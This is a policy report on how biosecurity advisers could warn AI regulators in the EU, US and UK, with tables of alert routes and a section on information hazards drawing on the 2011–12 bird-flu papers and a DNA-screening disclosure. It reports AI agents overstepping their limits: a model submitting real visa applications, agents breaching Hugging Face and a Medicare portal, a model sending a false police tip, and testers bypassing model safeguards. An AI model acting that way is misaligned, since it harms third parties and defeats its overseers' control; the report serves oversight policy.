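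The Council's last clearly documented step on the regulation is a first policy debate among health ministers in Luxembourg on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The ministers agreed a common position on the directive the same day, but not on the regulation.

In Parliament, the public health and industry committees share responsibility for the regulation. Vytenis Povilas Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke wrote the draft report, and other members proposed hundreds of amendments, including the 255 in *Amendments 603-857*. Individual amendments show only what some members want, so as of early December 2026 it was still unclear whether either institution would keep, strengthen or weaken Article 52.

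Much of the debate has been about other parts of the law. EU Reporter describes the environment committee's opinion, the first from any parliamentary committee, as an early sign of a fight over longer intellectual-property protection for some new medicines. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, adopted its opinion, *Biotech Act* (2026), by 208 votes to none in March. It welcomes the draft's focus on biosafety and proposes requiring a licence to buy products of concern, as with the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. None of the opinion's 17 recommendations mentions the Advisory Group.

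This lack of attention could help Article 52 stay in the proposal, because nobody seems to be campaigning against it, but its gaps may also remain. Lawmakers could fix several of them with a sentence each. They could correct the reference in Article 53(2), name the AI Office as the department that must respond to alerts about biological models, and give it the same two weeks that it has for alerts from the panel. New powers over the developers of those models would be harder to agree on, because they would turn a law meant to reduce the burden on biotechnology into one that also regulates AI.

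## Alert routes in the United States, the United Kingdom and between countries

The European draft at least specifies who should warn whom, but no law or policy in the United States or Britain seems to require a biosecurity advisory body to tell the people who oversee AI about a dangerous model. Both governments employ scientists who test models for biological risks, and both take advice from biologists, but contact between the two groups depends mostly on which officials know each other. Most formal duties fall on AI companies, which have to report incidents that have already happened.

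### From health advisers to AI testers in Washington

Suppose an American evaluator had found the problem with Corvus, the imaginary chatbot that helps beginners through a laboratory step they usually fail, and had shown the results to a member of the NSABB. The member could not put Corvus on the board's agenda, and the board does not seem to have met since November 2024. But she could tell the NIH employee who manages the board.

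The officials best placed to check the results work at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

NIH and the centre have one formal connection, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it on 20 November 2024, the day before officials asked the NSABB for advice on AI. The department listed NIH among the members and said they would work together to develop evaluation methods, assess national security risks and try to break models' safeguards. The taskforce continued after the change of government and was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

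An NIH scientist on the taskforce could pass on a board member's concern within a day if the employee who manages the board knows which colleague to ask. But the taskforce's members are government agencies, so outside advisers have no seat. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the centre leads the evaluation of advanced models and works with agencies that understand biological risks, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains. This gives the testers a reason to consult biologists, but doesn't establish how a biologist could raise a concern with them.

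The White House science office is another possible link, because it is supposed to convene the interagency group on biology and AI promised in the July 2026 research policy. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, also attends meetings of the president's AI task force. He could pass a warning from one group to the other, but so far no published procedure covers this, so it would depend on his schedule.

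### What the testing centre could do with a warning

The centre tests companies' models by agreement. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported in May that three more developers had signed agreements, after OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. If Corvus's developer had such an agreement, the centre could ask for access and repeat the evaluator's experiment, but it could not require the developer to grant access.

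An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give national security agencies access to models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order targets the models most capable of cyberattacks and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials would need some other law, such as export controls, to stop a launch. A model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking might not get an early review.

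Specialised biological models, such as the imaginary protein designer Linnet, are even easier to miss. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the centre test the most capable biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from TRAINS. CSIS also warned that proposed budget cuts threatened the centre. Jassi Pannu, one of the two clear biosecurity specialists on the EU's AI panel, told a House subcommittee that Congress should let the centre define which biological models pose risks to society (Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). With such a definition, advisers would know which models to tell the centre about.

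The centre may also be losing some of its political independence. In November 2026 the Associated Press learned that officials had asked staff to report informally to an office of the White House, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). This could help with an urgent warning, because the testers would reach the president's staff without going through a cabinet department. But it would also let the president's staff discourage a finding before anyone had written it down, and informal reports leave little for Congress or a court to examine later.

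### The intelligence-led task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Within days, the task force told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies.

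The order was prompted by an incident unrelated to biology. Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, outside experts who advise the White House. One of the report's three subjects is "biosecurity and dual-use applications", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This is the closest the United States has come to asking standing advisers about biology on behalf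 of the people who oversee AI, but the request is for a one-off report.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a system through which companies, but not advisers, are expected to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the system should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

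On 16 October three federal agencies separately published voluntary guidance for developers. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant, unrequested actions that bypass its operator's safeguards. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that an action directed by an adversary, such as through hidden instructions, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The guidance also covers near-misses and sets up channels for reporting both to the agencies.

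These definitions suit an AI agent that hacks a company, but not most biological misuse, in which a person asks for help and the model provides it. If someone tricked Corvus into explaining how to alter a virus, the developer could report a jailbreak to Michael's system, but this would not be a control incident under the agencies' guidance. The evaluator's original finding was neither a jailbreak nor a control incident, because nobody attacked or tricked Corvus and it did what its users asked. The test only showed that Corvus was more useful to beginners than its developer had believed.

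Companies also have reason to keep quiet because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. In mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory penalties for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of Emergent, a software company. If that account is right, the administration moved from threats to incentives in about a month. The advice would not protect companies from private lawsuits.

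### What the companies have promised

A private evaluator can skip these officials and write directly to the company. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, has given developers training data and lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out before training. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says these went directly into the design of safeguards. This is probably the fastest way to get a model changed, but the government, other companies and advisers may never learn what the evaluator found, and the company alone decides whether the problem is serious.

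The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, might add another party to these alert routes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some in December, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

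The auditors have no deadline. An auditor who understood virology could notice that a company had ignored a result like the one for Corvus, and the board committee would be an obvious place to raise it. But the published commitments do not require the auditor to understand biology or to report such a problem to anyone outside the company.

### State reporting laws

State laws set the clearest reporting deadlines in the United States. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will allow 72 hours and use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). They add that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents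 break out of a test.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadlines. California's law counts actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also counts a loss of control or a theft of the model that injures somebody, and certain kinds of deception by the model against its developer. A test result like the one for Corvus would not qualify. The virus-research request that Anthropic blocked in May 2026 almost certainly would not qualify either, because nobody is known to have come to harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, even the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell short of the threshold.

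Biological advisers do not receive the reports. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. New York has assigned its reports to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Nothing suggests that Illinois sends its reports to biologists either. An emergency-services official who received a report about a toxin could call the state health department, but the law does not require it.

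In California, an adviser such as an NSABB member could file a report herself, because the state's reporting system must accept reports from the public as well as from companies. The state may review such a report but does not have to. She would also have to argue that a critical safety incident had taken place, which is hard to do when the danger has so far appeared only in a test.

### Proposals for Congress

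Laboratory rules do not fill the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the programme that controls certain listed germs and toxins.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the most ambitious recent plan. It makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools. It also argues for a biological monitoring system that would run continuously instead of starting up in each crisis, and includes legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. A system that monitors for disease would not detect Corvus, so the plan would have to rely on its rules for AI models to cover that case.

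A bill before Congress by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most advanced AI models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The department's national laboratories have biologists with security clearance, so the testers and the specialists would at least work for the same organisation. The 2026 bill on scattered biosecurity authorities would only require the White House to draw up a plan. Neither bill seems to give biosecurity advisers a right to warn an AI regulator, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

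### British testers and the Biothreats Radar

The AI Security Institute does most of Britain's testing of AI models for biological misuse. Its staff measure what models can teach a beginner and try to get past the models' safeguards. In one comparison, they took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in such protections, and that it had fixed some of them. Britain therefore has a working route for alerts from government testers to companies, but it depends on the companies' consent.

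The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) lists this "standing capability" to evaluate AI among its achievements, and says that officials helped companies develop their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The report also describes the Biothreats Radar, which a team in the Cabinet Office's National Situation Centre built to give ministers a nearly live picture of biological threats. The first version reached officials in May 2025. It combines public information and official assessments on human, animal and plant health. One page shows every threat the government is currently following, and others show the health system's remaining capacity.

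The Radar tracks outbreaks, so Corvus would never appear on it. The government could change this with little effort by adding a page for AI models that the institute considers worrying, since the Radar already goes to the officials who would have to respond. There is reason to limit the page to models that have crossed an agreed threshold, because a model is not an event and a crowded screen is easy to ignore.

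### Three British advisory groups

Two long-established British committees might be expected to spot a biological danger. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advises the workplace safety regulator and ministers on the risks from particular germs, including how securely laboratories must handle each one. The New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG) advises the chief medical officer and the health department on viruses that spread through the air. Members of both committees could check the virology in a warning about Corvus. But the committees begin their work with a particular germ, and no published rule seems to require either to contact the AI Security Institute about a model.

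The Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel comes closer. The science department set it up in 2023 with experts from industry, universities and think tanks. Lord (Patrick) Vallance, who led SAGE during the pandemic, chaired it in 2025. The panel's discussions led the department to make the overlap between AI and engineering biology one of its priorities. The panel also recommended guidance on how companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA, which the government then published on a voluntary basis. Officials therefore listen to the panel, at least on uncontroversial subjects.

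The panel meets once a quarter, so a member who learned about Corvus the day after a meeting would probably contact an official directly rather than wait about three months. The panel's secretariat could tell the AI Security Institute in person, since both are in the same department. This link may be sensible, but it relies on shared staff and could disappear when two or three people change jobs.

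Most of the documented links in Britain lead to ministers. A group of departmental chief scientific advisers gives expert advice on chemical, biological and radiological security to the lead minister and the senior official responsible. The Radar informs the central government's response to new threats. No comparable document seems to require the institute to tell the pathogen committees what it finds, or the committees to tell the institute what worries them.

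Informal links can work well. When a sheep in England caught bird flu in 2025, two agencies and the environment department quickly shared their data, and a standing group on infections that pass between animals and people produced a joint assessment. NERVTAG's chair, Peter Horby, also attended SAGE in 2020, so the two groups had much less need to write to each other. But the agencies in the sheep case had a group whose job was to compare their findings, and everyone involved knew that flu in a new species was their responsibility. A virologist who reads a test result about a chatbot may reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it. The simplest remedy would be to give the institute an observer's seat on both pathogen committees and require it to bring them any result above an agreed level.

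### The 24-hour duty to notify WHO

Countries have a much firmer rule for outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, each country must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The country must assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If it finds that an event may be an international emergency, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO must keep its own contact points available and offer to help the country assess how far the disease might spread.

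If WHO hears of an outbreak from a newspaper or a scientist, it must in turn ask the country concerned, which has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. WHO therefore knows when a country has failed to answer, but an adviser who hears nothing from a regulator cannot tell whether anyone has opened her message.

AI companies and governments had nothing like this in the summer of 2026. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for the delay. A reporting deadline would have addressed the delay, and a focal point would have given OpenAI a designated contact to alert.

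Deadlines do not guarantee prompt reporting. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a city website and an online disease-reporting service, not from a notification by China. They asked China for verification the next day, and China answered on 3 January, about a day late. WHO cannot fine a country that misses a deadline, and a country that reports promptly may lose tourists and trade. AI companies similarly worry that reporting could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Still, WHO had a focal point to ask, and later investigators could use the dates to measure the delay.

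A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't limit how long discovery takes. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July 2026. Hoefer writes that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 24-hour rule would have shortened that delay by only a few days. Most of the delay came before the company detected the tip, and companies can shorten that part only by monitoring their models more closely.

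The WHO duty requires governments to report public health events whatever their origin, including deliberate outbreaks. It would not apply to Corvus, because a test result is not an outbreak. The United States, where companies developed most of the leading models, also left WHO in January 2026. An equivalent duty for AI would probably need to be run by a different organisation.

### Networks of AI experts

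The most obvious host for an alert route between countries is the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. Its ten founding members include the American and British testing centres and the EU's AI Office, but not China. In December 2025 it took a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. Its members have run several joint tests, and CSIS would like it to help evaluate biological design tools. No public rule requires a member to tell the others when it finds a dangerous model.

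This is a missed opportunity because the members have different strengths. If American testers confirmed the problem with Corvus, they could do little without the developer's consent, whereas the AI Office could demand documents and order changes to the version sold in Europe. The testers' agreements with companies probably restrict what they may share, but a future agreement could let them send the AI Office a short notice naming the model and describing the concern in general terms. Some American officials would object that this invited a foreign regulator to act against an American company. They might accept it more readily if the developer received the notice at the same time.

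A few individuals already connect the systems. Pannu works in the United States and sits on the EU's AI panel, so she could propose a European alert based on American research. But she must keep whatever she learns through the panel confidential, so she can take a warning to the EU more easily than she can bring one back to the US government.

Britain and the United States also have a strategic dialogue on biological security, and in May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to make the subject part of their regular exchanges. Officials could bring up an AI model in either setting, but as with the TRAINS Taskforce, somebody would first have to think of it as a biological problem.

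The UN's scientific panel on AI has broader membership but works much more slowly. The General Assembly created it in 2025 with 40 experts from around the world. It publishes an annual summary of the evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so it would have difficulty addressing a state's use of a model to help build a biological weapon. The panel can help governments agree on how serious the overall danger is, but companies release many models between its annual reports.

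NTI's AIxBio Global Forum has the most relevant expertise. NTI lists more than 25 members, including a Google DeepMind employee, a scientist at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, and researchers from Tianjin University and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. The forum's working groups have covered biological design tools, risk assessment and evaluation. According to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, the forum has launched a group with evaluators from China, the EU, Britain and the United States to improve biological tests of AI models.

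The new forum could be useful. If evaluators in Beijing and London test beginners in the same way, a British official can interpret a Chinese result without repeating the experiment, which may matter a good deal when a strong Chinese model is free to download. But the forum is a private body, and although it can publish a statement and its members can call people they know, no government has promised to respond.

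### The routes compared

| Sender | Receiver | Trigger | Deadline to send | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Advisory Group on Biosecurity (proposed) | AI Act Scientific Panel | Reasonable grounds to suspect a biological systemic risk from a model the AI Act covers | None | None |
| EU Advisory Group on Biosecurity (proposed) | Commission and member states | The same suspicion about a biological model outside the AI Act | None | Must take "appropriate measures"; no time limit |
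| AI Act Scientific Panel | AI Office | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | None | Must decide within two weeks of a complete alert |
| US health advisers | Commerce testing centre | No written rule; possible contact through NIH | None | None |
| US AI companies | White House task force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | "Immediately"; system still in development | None announced |
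| AI companies in California | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None to the company |
| AI companies in New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | State authorities | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | None known |
| UK Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel | Science department | Members' discussion | None; meets quarterly | None known |
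| National focal point | WHO | Event that may be an international emergency | 24 hours after assessment | WHO must offer to help assess it |
| AI safety institutes | One another | Voluntary | None | None |
| AIxBio Global Forum | Public and governments | Members' judgement | None | None |

Deadlines for sending a warning apply only to companies and governments that know something has happened. Advisers have no such deadline, which is defensible because a committee that must decide within 72 hours may decide badly. The empty cells in the last column, where the receiver has no deadline to respond, are harder to defend. A receiver can acknowledge a message within a day without knowing whether the warning is correct, and two weeks should be enough to say whether anyone will look into it, as the AI Office already has to do for its own panel.

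The American and British governments could arrange this without new legislation. Each could give its testing centre a secure address that works at all hours, tell its biosecurity advisers to use it, and require the centre to reply. The centres would also have to accept warnings about what a model can do, as well as reports of what it has done. The centres would receive some poor warnings, but probably not many, since only a few dozen advisers would have the address.

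## Handling dangerous information in an alert

An alert needs evidence that will convince a regulator, but the most convincing evidence may also be the most useful to an attacker. Suppose the Advisory Group on Biosecurity wants to warn officials about Linnet, the imaginary protein-design model. If the group says only that Linnet is dangerous, officials have little reason to call its developer. If the group names the toxin, the screening software that missed the redesigned versions and the steps that produced them, anyone who obtains the alert has a set of instructions. Under the draft Biotech Act, the Commission and 27 governments would each receive a copy.

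An alert can contain information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Instructions are the obvious example, but news that something is possible can also encourage an attacker who had doubted it. If an alert names a model that anyone can download, attackers learn which one to choose. Naming Corvus, the imaginary chatbot, would be less risky because its company could restrict it the same day.

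### Ways to limit what an alert reveals

| Tool | How the group might use it for Linnet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice with a restricted annex | The notice says that a protein-design model may weaken DNA screening, and the annex holds the evidence | A vague notice may convince nobody |
| Graded access | Officials see the conclusions, evaluators see the test results, and DNA suppliers see what they need to fix their software | Somebody has to judge every request |
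| Security clearance | Vetted members read intelligence about who wants the model | Vetting is slow and excludes some experts |
| Secure channels | The group sends the annex through an encrypted system instead of by email | The protection ends when a recipient copies the file |
| Delayed publication | The details stay secret until suppliers have updated their software | Without an end date, the delay can become permanent |
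| Telling the developer first | The company can postpone the release | It can also bring the release forward or call its lawyers |

The first two tools matter most, because different readers need different information. An official deciding whether to ask for a company's test results needs to know what the model did, who tested it and how sure the experts are, but doesn't need any protein sequences. Evaluators repeating the test need the sequences, but there may be only three or four such people. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to the models, with tiers of access for different users.

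Graded access needs rules on who may see the secret material and somebody to hold it. In 2011 the American government tried to withhold parts of two scientific papers before it had either.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011–2012

In the autumn of 2011, officials asked the NSABB to review two unpublished, NIH-funded studies of H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Each team had produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died.

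The board unanimously advised that the papers report their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members later called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". The health department agreed and in December passed the advice to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. In a press statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the government said it was working on a secure way to share the details with people who legitimately needed them, such as scientists who track flu viruses.

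The system for sharing the withheld details was not ready in time. In January the researchers paused this line of work for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back. In February WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened versions under tight security. They asked who would hold the missing details, who would qualify to see them and how recipients would keep them confidential, and found no arrangement that could be set up quickly. Some pointed out that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts because the methods were not new. The group concluded that withholding details was not viable for these two papers.

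Export law made selective sharing even harder. Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, explained that American export rules exempt fundamental research only if scientists publish and share it broadly. Once an author removes a detail from a paper, sending that detail to a colleague abroad may require a licence. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions both countries' export rules as an obstacle to a sharing system.

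The board met again, in closed session, on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read revised versions of the papers, questioned the authors, and heard unpublished data on the virus and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might improve surveillance, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to withhold health information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and that surveillance programmes were too weak to benefit soon. Both sides saw a critical need for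 a controlled way to share sensitive findings.

In April 2012, NIH director Francis Collins announced that the government accepted the board's advice (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The new information explains part of the board's reversal. Members also no longer had a way to share the details only with the people who needed them, so they had to choose between sharing them with everyone or with no one.

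### The dispute over the March meeting

Two weeks after the vote, *Science*'s news service published a leaked letter from Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters. He wrote that NIH officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce that outcome, although he did not suggest a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the decision would affect them. He also called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard, because it ignored the risk that careless scientists might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter in detail. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*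 reported the same complaint for *Nature*.

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge point by point. She said her staff had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comment from Osterholm. She also said that NIH had received no suggestions from him for other experts, and that officials from WHO and the agriculture department had represented the people who track and control the virus. She said she was not allowed to discuss the briefing's details, but that many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful".

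An outsider could settle the dispute over the agenda by reading the emails, but would need a clearance to settle the one over the briefing. Even the people who attended the briefing disagreed about its quality. NIH was also poorly placed to judge its own fairness, because it had funded both studies and, as Harris noted, also funded and staffed the board.

The episode led some editors to reject selective sharing. *Nature* decided in 2012 that it would not remove key findings or share them only with chosen readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, later told a committee that removing data prevents proper peer review and follow-up research, and asked how a university could keep such information confidential. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), *Nature* sought technical assessments of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and did not reject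 any of them over the risk. Other journals have withheld details without much trouble. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two articles on a new toxin after the authors agreed to leave out its genetic sequence.

### How Microsoft disclosed a weakness in DNA screening

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often failed to flag them. They relied on computer predictions, so they did not show that the redesigned proteins would still do harm. But if they had published at once, attackers would have learned about the gap before suppliers could close it.

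They borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually keep it quiet until a fix is ready. Horvitz and his co-authors described on a podcast from Microsoft Research whom they told, in roughly this order:

1. *Two large DNA suppliers*, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which tested the redesigned proteins against their own software.
2. *A few trusted contacts*, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office.
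3. *A confidential team* of screening specialists, who helped to measure the weakness and develop fixes over ten months.
4. *The International Gene Synthesis Consortium*, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations, which learned about the problem and the fix together in about July 2024.
5. *The public*, through a preliminary paper in December 2024 and a fuller one in *Science* in October 2025.

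Choosing the third group was awkward because the team needed more experts, but each one added to the risk of a leak. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the team considered anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the work within a few hours already close enough to the problem to be worth including. This rule is sensible for recruiting known colleagues but would be a bad one for admitting strangers, since skill is no evidence of good intentions.

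The researchers then had the same problem with their paper as the bird-flu scientists had with theirs. Government agencies and biosecurity groups gave them contradictory advice, and their first version withheld sensitive details. *Science* rejected that version as too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

This time, a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), agreed to hold the missing material. IBBIS keeps it in three tiers. The least sensitive contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds whether the screening software caught them, and the most sensitive contains the researchers' code. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. Anyone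 refused access receives the reasons and can dispute them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk subsides and let another organisation take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said the authors had asked whether publishing each item would change the risk at all, given what an attacker could already do. The final paper contains much information that the preliminary one left out. An advisory group could apply the same test to each line of an annex, and would probably find that it could share more than its members first assumed.

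IBBIS's rules resolve most of the questions left open at the Geneva meeting. But the circumstances were unusually favorable, because a software update could reduce the danger, only a fairly small industry had to install it, and the suppliers wanted it. No equivalent update exists for thousands of downloaded copies of Linnet. The software update will also become outdated, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like the study repeated every six months.

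Microsoft's researchers chose whom to tell and could reach chief executives and White House officials directly, which a graduate student who found the next weakness could not do. Alexanian wants AI developers to have a standing way to warn the people who must respond, before a paper comes out. A biosecurity advisory group with a secure address could provide one. The NSABB has met too rarely to do so, although the request it received about AI in 2024 included a question about limiting information hazards from published computer-based research, according to NIH.

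### Confidentiality and clearance in the EU

All 60 members of the AI Act Scientific Panel signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work, according to the European Commission. The EU's founding treaty also forbids members of EU committees to disclose professional secrets, particularly about companies, even after they leave. Neither confidentiality duty requires a background check.

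The draft Biotech Act's group would probably work under rules similar to the European Commission's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for a group of national authorities that assesses security risks in biotechnology. Under those terms, members and invited experts must observe professional secrecy, follow the EU's rules on classified information and use "adequately secured channels" for sensitive discussions. The Commission publishes agendas and minutes unless this would harm an interest such as public security or a company's business. Members who lose a vote may attach their reasons to the group's advice.

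Stricter rules apply to classified information. The EU has four classification levels, and for all but the lowest, readers need a security clearance, normally after vetting by their national authorities. If every member of the biosecurity group had a clearance, they could all read the same file and wouldn't have to vote on a summary.

Requiring security clearance would narrow the group's membership. Vetting can take months, and checks on people from outside the EU may take longer or prove impossible. The AI panel's two members who are clearly biosecurity specialists both come from outside the EU. Some scientists would refuse to apply because clearance can limit what they publish and whom they work with. Many of the remaining candidates would already be advising defence ministries and might share the ministries' assumptions about which threats matter.

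Clearance also makes discussion less open. A member who votes for an alert because of an intelligence report may be unable to tell her colleagues why. They would have to decide whether to trust her, and the regulator would receive weaker reasons than those that persuaded her.

It would be better to give security clearances to five or six of the 25 members, chosen to cover virology, AI testing and DNA screening. They would read the classified file and write a version for the other members. Intelligence agencies often do something similar with a "tear line", a mark in a report below which the text is safe to share more widely. Because NSABB members judged the same briefing so differently, at least two cleared members should confirm that the shared version is fair, and they should say so if they disagree.

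Most alerts should not need classified evidence. Members could use ordinary confidentiality rules and a restricted annex to protect test results supplied by developers and independent evaluators.

### Judging alerts that the public cannot read

Secrecy keeps instructions from attackers, but it can also hide mistakes. Harris points out that in dual-use biology, researchers, their institutions and journal editors all have an interest in publishing. With alerts about AI models, though, most of the people involved have an interest in keeping quiet. The company may not want customers to hear about the alert, the AI Office may not want to explain why it closed the alert, and members may be glad if nobody notices a false alarm.

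The NSABB showed in 2012 that a closed meeting can still produce a useful public account. Its six pages of findings gave the votes and the reasons of both the majority and the dissenters, but left out the details that worried members. By comparison, the European Commission's page on the AI panel has one sentence on the special meeting of October 2026. It lists the subjects, but not what the experts concluded or whether they disagreed.

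A yearly list of alerts would be a good start. Harris attached to her testimony an NIH table of all six manuscripts the government had sent to the NSABB by 2016, with the date, the board's advice and the outcome of each. An AI biosecurity group could publish the same details for its alerts, replacing the model's name with a broad category where necessary. The list should also show how long the regulator took to answer. American law already requires something similar for closed NSABB meetings. Under the charter that NIH publishes, the health secretary must specify the legal exception that justifies closing a meeting, and an annual report must summarise the board's activities and recommendations.

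Counts alone can mislead, however. Suppose the group sends 50 alerts that each just meet the 2% threshold from the earlier example. If the cases are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 models is dangerous (0.98^50). Newspapers would then understandably call the group alarmist, and it could defend itself only if it had published the threshold beforehand.

Publishing the number of alerts can also reveal too much. If the group reports a single alert in the month when a company postpones a release, readers will guess which model it concerned. Publishing the number once a year makes this harder but leaves the public uninformed for longer.

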